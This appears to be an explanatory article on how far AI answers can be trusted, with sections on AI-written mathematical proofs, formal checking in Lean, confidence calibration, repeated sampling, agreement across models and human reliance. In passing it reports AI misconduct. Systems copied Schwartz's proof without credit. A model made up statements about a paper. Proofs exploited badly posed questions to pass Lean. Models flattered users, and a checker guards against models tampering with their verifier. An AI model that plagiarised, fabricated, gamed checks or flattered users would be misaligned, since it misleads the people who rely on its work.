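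Problem 5 concerns a random process with a very irregular driving force. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro skipped the central difficulty by citing a known result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would struggle to find the error. But ProofCouncil, which runs mainly on the same model, solved the problem with a new argument that proved slightly more than the human solution had, and all three referees called the proof essentially flawless.

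Correct solutions could still be unfit to publish. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two of them reused his argument down to the labels on his diagrams without citing him, and the third cited him only as background for a different part. A journal would call that plagiarism, and a reader who plans to publish the proof could be in serious trouble. It doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the statement is true.

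By October the results were better. The organizers set ten new problems, whose human solutions ran to as many as 12 pages, and scored correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work separately. They also introduced negative marks for wrong proofs. First Proof (2026) announced the main results, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the scores of all five systems. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the base models.

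| System, October 2026 | Main model | Correct, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, with others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems. The whole set cost $36, or about $5 per correct proof. ProofCouncil solved two more but cost $1,852 more. With only ten problems, chance could explain much of the rise from five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to seven for Astra, because the 95% interval for seven out of ten is 40% to 89%. The fall in price from $117 to $36 is much stronger evidence of progress.

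Siege, the cautious entrant, declined five problems and got three of the other five right, so its precision when answering was 60%, below Astra's 70%. With one point for each correct proof, Siege would outscore Astra only if the penalty for each failed proof were more than four points, and both scores would then be below zero.

Even correct proofs often needed more work. Seven of Astra's ten solutions were correct, but referees found the citations adequate in only four, so a mathematician could have published at most 40% of the solutions without tracking down missing sources. ProofCouncil's citations were adequate in seven solutions, but a third of its solutions got negative marks for exposition.

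### Famous problems and the missing denominator

While First Proof was testing lemmas, AI was solving problems that had been famous for decades. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample he had found with Claude Fable 5 to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial maps can be reversed. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on problems where no one had made progress on the main question for at least ten years. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, followed in November.

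Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an existence proof. They establish that AI can do highly significant mathematics, but a user can't infer from them how likely the next answer is to be right, because the list of successes would look the same whether 40 solved problems came from 50 attempts or 4,000. OpenAI put the cost of each of its ten published results at less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

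Terence Tao argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that the claim that AI can do research mathematics means little unless it comes with the cost, the amount of human supervision and the success rate.

A larger OpenAI release in October contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were solved in full and another 27% in special cases. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems tried. Hundreds of solved problems in one day is an astonishing achievement, but a mathematician who picked one of those 4,000 problems would have had only about a 1 in 17 chance of a full answer. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

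*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides the most controlled measurement on open problems. Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, chose what he considered its hardest and most interesting open problems, which became 68 conjectures. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof that the Lean proof checker accepted. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

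Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. The table includes the attempts from the main test.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra solved two of the problems every time, three some of the time and the great majority never, so the 3% is not the chance of success on each problem. Repeated attempts help with the three it sometimes solved, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000 for five solutions, or about $44,000 each, compared with $10,000 each in the main test. One of the five was problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 and called perhaps his first serious problem.

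Within a few weeks, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on the Erdős problems and 70% on the First Proof problems. Specialists had failed to solve the Erdős problems for decades, while the First Proof contributors had already found fairly short solutions to theirs. Astra also had to write its Erdős proofs in Lean, which a model can fail to do even when it has found a correct argument. The success rate should be closer to 70% for a user's lemma and closer to 3% for a famous conjecture.

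### What a machine-checked proof changes

When people have to read every attempt, a low success rate takes up a lot of their time. In June, 30 referees met for two days to judge 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution and three and a half days for each one that passed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solutions cost about $12 each to generate, far less than the expert time needed to judge them.

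A user who has Lean check the proofs can run a hundred attempts, discard the 97 that fail, and trust the three that pass as fully as if the model never made mistakes. A lower success rate means paying for more attempts, but it doesn't make a proof that has passed less trustworthy.

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an extreme case, runs to about 17 million lines. Reading it at one line per second without sleep would take more than six months, so nobody will check it by eye or needs to. Somebody still has to read the statement being proved, but this can be short. In OpenAI's October release, the Lean statement of an important step towards the hypothesis was only nine lines long and used the standard library's definition of the relevant function. Leech and colleagues conclude that this leaves little room for rigging.

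In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, a program called Comparator checks that the submitted theorem is identical to a trusted copy of the statement. It also rejects any proof that changes a definition or adds an assumption, and it reruns the proof from scratch in isolation so that a model can't pass by tampering with its own copy of Lean.

Formal checking does not catch the other faults in the Erdős study. If someone had formalized the same misreadings, Lean would have accepted all 50 of the empty solutions. It also does not detect that a proof already appeared in an old paper, or that the model copied its main idea from Schwartz. Much of mathematics cannot yet be checked in Lean because its library lacks the definitions or background theorems. Of the 372 problems in the October release, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and readers still depend on experts for the rest.

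People may also learn nothing from a checked proof until someone explains it. Bloom wrote informal accounts of Astra's five Erdős solutions and describes his accounts as placeholders until experts write proper papers. While working through the disproof of problem 1, he rewrote the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) because he found that a more natural way to see why it works.

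## Checking whether a particular answer is right

The proof checker Lean can confirm a proof without anyone having to trust the model that wrote it. Few technical answers come with such a checker, but a reader can compare most of them with something outside the model, such as a running program, a manual or a calculation. Checks that use only models are quick and work in any subject, but they miss more errors, because a model that got the answer wrong may lack the information needed to detect the mistake.

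The times below are rough estimates for an ordinary question.

| Check | Time | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying the units or a limiting case | A minute | Wrong formulas and conversion factors | A wrong constant with the right units |
| Recomputing a number another way | A few minutes | Slips in arithmetic | Wrong starting figures |
| Finding the claim in the cited source | A few minutes | Invented and misread sources | Errors in the source itself |
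| Running the code on a case with a known result | Minutes to an hour | Faults that the case triggers | Faults in other cases |
| Asking for a confidence | Seconds | Some doubtful answers | Confident mistakes |
| Asking again in a fresh conversation | A minute | Guesses that change from run to run | Mistakes the model repeats |
| Asking a different model | A minute | Mistakes the two models don't share | Shared misconceptions |
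| Asking for the strongest objection | A minute | Some overlooked conditions | Anything the model doesn't know |

### Checks outside the model

Suppose GPT says that a 50-gigabyte backup takes about eight minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second line. Dividing 50,000 by 100 gives 500 seconds, or about eight minutes, but the units don't cancel, because the 50,000 is in megabytes and the 100 is in megabits per second. A byte has eight bits, so the backup takes 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes.

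One way to check a formula is to try it on an extreme case where the correct result is obvious. The formula for repeated questions divides the total number of answers by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where k is the number of times each question is asked and r is the correlation between grades on the same question. If all five repeats of each question always get the same grade, r is 1, and 50 questions asked five times should count as 50 answers. The formula gives 250/5 = 50. If a model had written k instead of k − 1, the result would have been about 42, fewer than the number of different questions.

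It helps to recompute a number by a different method, because following the model's steps can repeat a wrong assumption. To find the range of addresses in 10.0.12.0/22, for example, the engineer can subtract 22 from 32 to get ten free bits. Ten bits make 1,024 addresses, or four blocks of 256, so the range ends at 10.0.15.255.

Running without an error message is weak evidence that code is correct. In the Purdue study of ChatGPT's programming answers, only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors. An engineer whose query should return each customer's latest order can test it on a copy of the database cut down to three customers, including one with no orders and one with two orders placed at the same moment. If she writes down the result she expects before running the query, she is less likely to accept a wrong result because it looks plausible.

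A citation is evidence only after somebody has opened the source and found the claim there. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* that Claude Fable 5, which he used to help prepare the paper, gave him accurate tables from his result files and three false statements about the paper's design and code, all in the same tone. He noticed inconsistencies and went back to the documents, but he would have found nothing wrong if he had checked only the numbers.

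Even a strict check can pass an answer to the wrong question. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempt open conjectures and formalized its solutions in Lean. Two solutions exploited the absence of conditions that the written questions should have included. In one, setting a constant to zero made an equation impose no real constraint. Lean accepted both proofs, but neither solved the problem the mathematicians had meant to pose.

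### How to test a stated confidence

Readers often judge an answer by how sure it sounds, which is only a rough guide to whether it is right. Sadi and colleagues studied five open models and found that answers with a hedge such as "I think" were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without one. A hedge is therefore a reason to check an answer, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the answer is right.

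Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage makes that confidence easier to test. An evaluator grades the answers and groups them into bands by stated confidence, such as 80–89%. A reliability table then compares the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two figures, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

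ECE = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

The Brier score gives each answer a score of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then averages these scores. Lower is better, and someone who states 50% every time scores 0.25.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The 71% in Yona and colleagues' simulation is the same measure.

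Suppose two models give the same ten answers, seven right and three wrong, but state different confidences.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in six of the right answers | 70% | 95% |
| Confidence in the seventh right answer | 70% | 40% |
| Confidence in the three wrong answers | 70% | 40% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.086 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.93 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21. But it doesn't help a reader find the three errors. Somebody with time to check four answers would have to pick them at random and would catch 1.2 errors on average.

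Model B is less well calibrated. It gave six answers with 95% confidence and all were right, a gap of 5 points. It gave four with 40% confidence and only one was right, a gap of 15 points. The weighted average gap is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. But a reader who checks the four answers at 40% catches all three errors.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) found a real case of this in Qwen2-VL. On clear images, the reliability diagrams for the model's stated confidence and for the confidence calculated from its internal probabilities looked the same, but the AUROC was 0.49 for the stated confidence and 0.92 for the internal one.

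The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking, but it also falls when a model gets more answers right. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores 0.05, far better than Model B, even though its AUROC is only 0.5. AUROC is the measure to use for deciding which answers to check.

### Stated confidence in recent models

The best recent models state their confidence fairly accurately on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. Some had deliberately unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model that guessed at random among the four options and stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on the Brier measure.

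| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer with web access | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser. Flash-Lite was one of the newest models in the test, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good confidence estimates. The human result comes from one volunteer who had a minute per question, so it is a rough comparison.

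Longer tasks give worse results, and the models differ more on them. Sánchez had six models answer 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, three times each, and give each answer a confidence from 0 to 100. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90%, so a user could not have picked out the doubtful ones with a cut-off at 90%. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right.

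Claude Fable 5 used more of the confidence scale. It gave 97 answers a confidence of at least 90%, and about 95% of those were right. Of the other 26, about 69% were right. A user who checked only those 26 would have caught eight of the model's 13 errors.

These figures probably exaggerate the overconfidence somewhat. Sánchez's automatic grader marked some right answers wrong because they used an unlisted form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". The 123 answers also came from only 41 different questions.

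*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of proof tasks. The stated confidence of some other models was usually off by 70 to 90 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 was right only 41% of the time, so a model's stated confidence can be fairly accurate even when the model is weak at the task.

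A model's stated confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones better in some subjects than in others. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three mid-sized open reasoning models in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. The AUROC for a single stated confidence averaged 0.79 in engineering, 0.75 in physics and 0.72 in computer science. In law it averaged only 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

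One reason is that many models rarely report low confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question from three small open models, and fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for accurate confidence. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

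A model can also greatly overestimate its chances on problems it hasn't tried yet. In August 2026, Khaitan and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. They excluded 13 that were already solved or badly posed. The model then worked on the conjectures until 1 September.

| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Settled |
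|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

If the model's stated chances had been accurate, it would have found about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Its calibration error was 0.51, and its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. Its ratings still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. It settled four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician could reasonably use the ratings to choose what to try first, but not to estimate the chance of success.

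Two features of the study make the model look worse than it would on everyday answers. The model picked the conjectures using its own estimates, so the selection favours those it overrated. It also gave the estimates before starting work, and predicting whether an attempt will succeed is a different task from judging a finished answer. The ranking result is uncertain because it depends on nine successes, several of which used the same method.

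Asking a model how confident it is after it has solved a problem doesn't always give a better estimate than asking beforehand. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the two and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much less well calibrated on logic problems after working through them.

The engineer can find out whether GPT's stated confidence predicts its accuracy on her own questions. When she runs her 100-question test, she asks for a confidence percentage with every answer and makes a reliability table from the grades. If GPT gives 95% for nearly everything, she can stop asking for percentages. If its answers below 80% fail far more often than the rest, she can check those first.

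### Asking the same question again

A model selects each token partly by chance, so when it doesn't know a fact, it often gives different answers on different runs. Repeating the question in a new conversation each time can reveal this. In the same conversation, the model may repeat its first answer because that answer is part of the text it is continuing.

Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes a test in which Mesut Cicek and his colleagues asked ChatGPT whether research had supported each of 719 hypotheses from papers in business journals. They asked every question ten times in identical words. The free ChatGPT-3.5 was right 76.5% of the time in 2024, and the free ChatGPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time in 2025. ChatGPT was consistently right on only 73% of the hypotheses, and for several it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

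It recognized 16.4% of the false hypotheses. By calculation from these figures, answering "true" every time would have scored at least 72%, because most of the hypotheses had been supported. Ten replies of "true" may therefore have reflected a tendency to say "true" more than knowledge of the research. Both models were also weaker than the leading models of their time, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

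With true-or-false questions, anyone can count the replies. With open questions, the same answer comes in many wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced a measure that compares meanings instead of words. Its simplest version has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
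2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each implies the other. Another language model can make this judgement.
3. Calculate the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

If p is the share of answers in a group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Suppose the engineer asks ten times how long PostgreSQL waits by default before it checks for a deadlock. Six replies give one second, in forms such as "1s" and "1,000 milliseconds". Three give five seconds, and one gives ten. The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is

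−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Ten replies with the same meaning would give 0, and ten replies with different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30. A value of 0.90 is a good reason to open the manual, which lists the answer as one second. She hardly needs the formula for a single question, since she can see that the replies disagree. The number is useful for software that sorts thousands of answers.

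Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated on the exact wording. The models tested, which included LLaMA 2, are now old.

Grouping is the step most likely to go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely fabrication.

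Long replies need another step, because two good explanations of the same fault may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. A reader can do much the same by hand. If an explanation depends on one setting, she can ask about that setting alone in a new conversation.

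Combining repetition with stated confidence works better than either alone. Del and colleagues asked each question twice and averaged the agreement between the answers with the stated confidence. In science and engineering subjects, this gave an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.76 for agreement among eight answers and 0.78 for the average confidence from eight answers. Asking twice and requesting a percentage each time is therefore better than asking eight times and using only one of these measures.

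### Mistakes that repeat

If a model gives incompatible answers to the same question, at most one of them can be right. Getting the same answer every time is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct, because a model that learned a common misconception may repeat it consistently. Farquhar and colleagues did not design their method to catch this kind of error.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for errors that a model repeated with the same meaning in all 15 further samples. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made about as many of these errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer inconsistent errors. Comparing repeated answers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve.

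On these consistent errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, which is about chance or worse. This follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors, since answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy near zero. More surprisingly, other methods also got worse, including one that uses the model's internal activity.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) describes an experiment in which students on a university course sampled 50 answers to each of GPQA's graduate-level science questions. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed. On those questions, the agreed answer was wrong 48% of the time, only slightly below the 52% error rate over all the questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when told to reason step by step, was wrong on 28% of the questions where its answers agreed that strongly.

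GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and answered without a reasoning stage, so the 48% doesn't apply to current models. But it shows that agreement can be nearly worthless on questions at the limit of a model's ability.

### Asking a different model

A second model has different training, so it may not share the first one's mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error.

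Other studies find much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

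These results are more consistent than they first appear. The 60% and 87% are based only on questions that more than one model got wrong, while the 9.6% also includes questions the second model got right. Multiple-choice tests also offer only a few tempting wrong options, whereas a free answer can be wrong in many more ways.

To see how useful a second model's opinion is, suppose GPT gets 80 of 100 questions right and the second model agrees with it on 72 of those. Of the 20 that GPT gets wrong, the second model also gets ten wrong, and it gives the same wrong answer as GPT on six of those ten, in line with the 60% from Kim and colleagues.

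| | GPT right | GPT wrong | Chance that GPT is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models agree | 72 | 6 | 92% |
| The models disagree | 8 | 14 | 36% |

If the second model agrees with GPT, the chance that GPT is right rises from 80% to 92%, which is useful but far from proof. Disagreement is more informative because it lowers the chance to 36%. If the second model repeated 12 of GPT's 20 mistakes, agreement would raise the chance only to 86%.

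Adding more models helps less than it seems to. In the Colombian test, the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a vote couldn't identify which. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so by the same formula as for repeated questions, 30 estimates from different models were worth only 1.65 independent ones. An average of 30 estimates could therefore look precise and still be far off.

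*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues for consulting several models because, when their mistakes are unrelated, their wrong answers differ while their right answers match. Resampling one model, by contrast, can make its most common mistake the majority answer. This reasoning is sound for unrelated mistakes, and asking a second model is usually better than asking the first a tenth time. But how far the mistakes are unrelated varies with the subject and is hard to measure. Sánchez put the average correlation between six companies' models at 0.43 with his original grader and 0.21 after provisional corrections.

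Agreement among models is least trustworthy when the answer is a matter of interpretation. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models diagnose why students were struggling in mathematics tutoring sessions. The models agreed substantially with one another (kappa 0.76 to 0.78) but less with the human experts' settled diagnoses (0.52 to 0.60). Judging the diagnoses by the models' agreement alone would have made them seem more reliable than they were.

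### Objecting to the answer

A user can also ask a model for the strongest objection to an answer. It is best to do this in a new conversation and present the answer as a proposal without naming its author, so that the model's objection isn't influenced by having given the answer earlier. The model will usually produce an objection whether the answer is right or wrong, so an objection alone is little evidence of an error. It is useful if it leads to a check outside the model. For example, a user can test "this query drops customers who have no orders" in a minute. An objection such as "this may not work in all environments" is too vague to test.

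When users dispute an answer in the same conversation, they often take the model's tone as a sign of whether they were right. Alnasser and colleagues tested this with 32,340 replies to scripted objections. The models apologized, praised the user or otherwise sided with them in 85% of replies, yet kept the original claim unchanged in 65%. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and in 59% of those the models still kept the claim. They apologized in 22.5% of replies to mildly worded objections and 42.4% of replies to strongly worded ones. Users can therefore check whether the model changed its answer by comparing the new claim with the old one rather than relying on an apology.

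The models dropped the claim in 15.1% of replies and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. GPT-5.2 dropped it 0.8% of the time, and the small DeepSeek 7B 40% of the time. The scripted objections, such as "That's completely false", contained no new information, and about 96% of the factual answers had been right, so a model that gave up one of those answers was nearly always deferring to the user.

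A dropped answer may still be weak evidence of an error, if the model drops wrong answers more readily than right ones. Suppose it has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and an objection that gives no reasons makes it drop 15% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It drops 12 right answers and eight wrong ones, so a dropped answer still has a 60% chance of being right. Older models changed their answers more readily. Alnasser and colleagues cite an experiment in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17% on average.

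When the scripted user asked about evidence or sources, the models kept their claims more often than average, by 4.8 percentage points on factual questions and 9.4 on requests for advice. So "Where does the documentation say that?" is a better response than "That's wrong", and it asks for something the user can look up. Only 12% of all the replies named a source.

A changed answer is good evidence when it comes with a reason that the user can confirm, such as an arithmetic slip or a line in the manual. The reason should convince her even without the apology. Fable 5 admitted to Sánchez that it had made up its three statements, but he knew they were false because he had read the documents.

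The user's objection may also contain a new fact, which is a good reason for a model to change its answer. Suppose the engineer objects that GPT's explanation for the slow query can't be right because the server runs an older version of PostgreSQL, and GPT gives a new explanation. To find out whether the version or the objection changed the answer, she can ask again in a new conversation, including the version but not the objection. If GPT still gives the new explanation, it was probably responding to the version.

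## Deciding how far to rely on an answer

People don't have time to check every answer, so they have to choose which ones to use without checking. Experiments show that they choose badly when they have only the text to go by, and that they learn how far to trust a model mainly by finding out which of its answers were right.

### What readers can tell from the text

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were right. Each person saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. Participants never saw those probabilities.

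The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. The readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because the researchers included many questions that the models were unsure of, and the models got only 50% to 63% right.

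A second experiment varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the barest replies gave only the answer and a confidence level. Readers became more confident in the answers as the explanations got longer, but no better at spotting errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

These models are old, but a much larger experiment also found that readers can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. In the wrong physics answer, the chatbot multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, so it calculated that a 2 kg block pushed with 4 newtons would accelerate at 8 m/s² instead of 2. Readers rated the accuracy of right answers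 at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63, on a five-point scale.

Some of the screenshots also showed a high or low confidence level, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. Readers rated the answers 3.77 with high confidence and 3.62 with low, so this arbitrary label affected their ratings as much as whether the answer was right. These readers had nothing at stake, and someone who needs the answer may check it more carefully. But even the programmers in the Purdue study, who could run the code, often missed the errors.

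### Why people get less from a model than it can give

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study run at Oxford with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read descriptions of everyday medical problems, chose a level of care from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used their usual sources, mostly search engines and health websites.

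When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models' answers included at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and were less likely to name a relevant condition.

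Information was lost at several points in the conversations. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out details the model needed. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. Participants then left many of these correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. The conditions participants named in their final answers were hardly better, with 39% correct.

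The gap in naming conditions may be smaller than it looks. One match was enough to count as correct, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had an advantage. The study also ran from August to October 2024, and newer models are better. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), six newer models chose an acceptable level of urgency 81.8% of the time on a different set of cases. But that test had no human users, so it can't show whether people now get more of the benefit.

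Someone with a technical problem can avoid some of these losses by including the software version, the full error message and anything they have already tried in the first message. Open questions also help. Some participants in the Oxford study asked questions like "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed the model's answers.

Readers can also miss a correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) showed 300 people replies to a student whose request for study material contained a false statement. Such replies averaged 47 lines, only two or three of which contained the correction. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time after reading replies that called it wrong outright, and 28.7% of the time when the correction was indirect. The pattern was similar for German speakers but not for Chinese speakers. A reader should therefore look for any sentence that disagrees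 with the question before using the rest of the reply.

### What helps, and what only changes how much people trust

Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were less confident in a model's answer when it included "I am not sure" and more confident when it included "I am sure". In the cases where this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

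However, the readers' own answers did not become more accurate, because readers can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when readers rejected the model's answer and chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. In an unfamiliar subject, it is therefore better to check a doubtful answer than to guess at another.

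A percentage is no clearer than words unless readers know what it refers to. Some of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took 85% confidence as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or a sign that the chatbot had already checked the answer. More detailed displays can backfire too. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with a model's answers. Highlighting the uncertain words made people agree with the model more often, and showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step made them check elsewhere less. None of the displays reliably made people's own answers more accurate.

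Providing sources has worked better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions and varied what came with the model's answer.

| What the reply contained | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
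| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers is high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. The first row also shows undertrust, since people rejected a third of the right answers that came without support. Explanations reduced undertrust but also made people accept more wrong answers. Sources alone reduced both errors. Chatbots that search the web usually give both sources and an explanation, and with both, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as with the answer alone.

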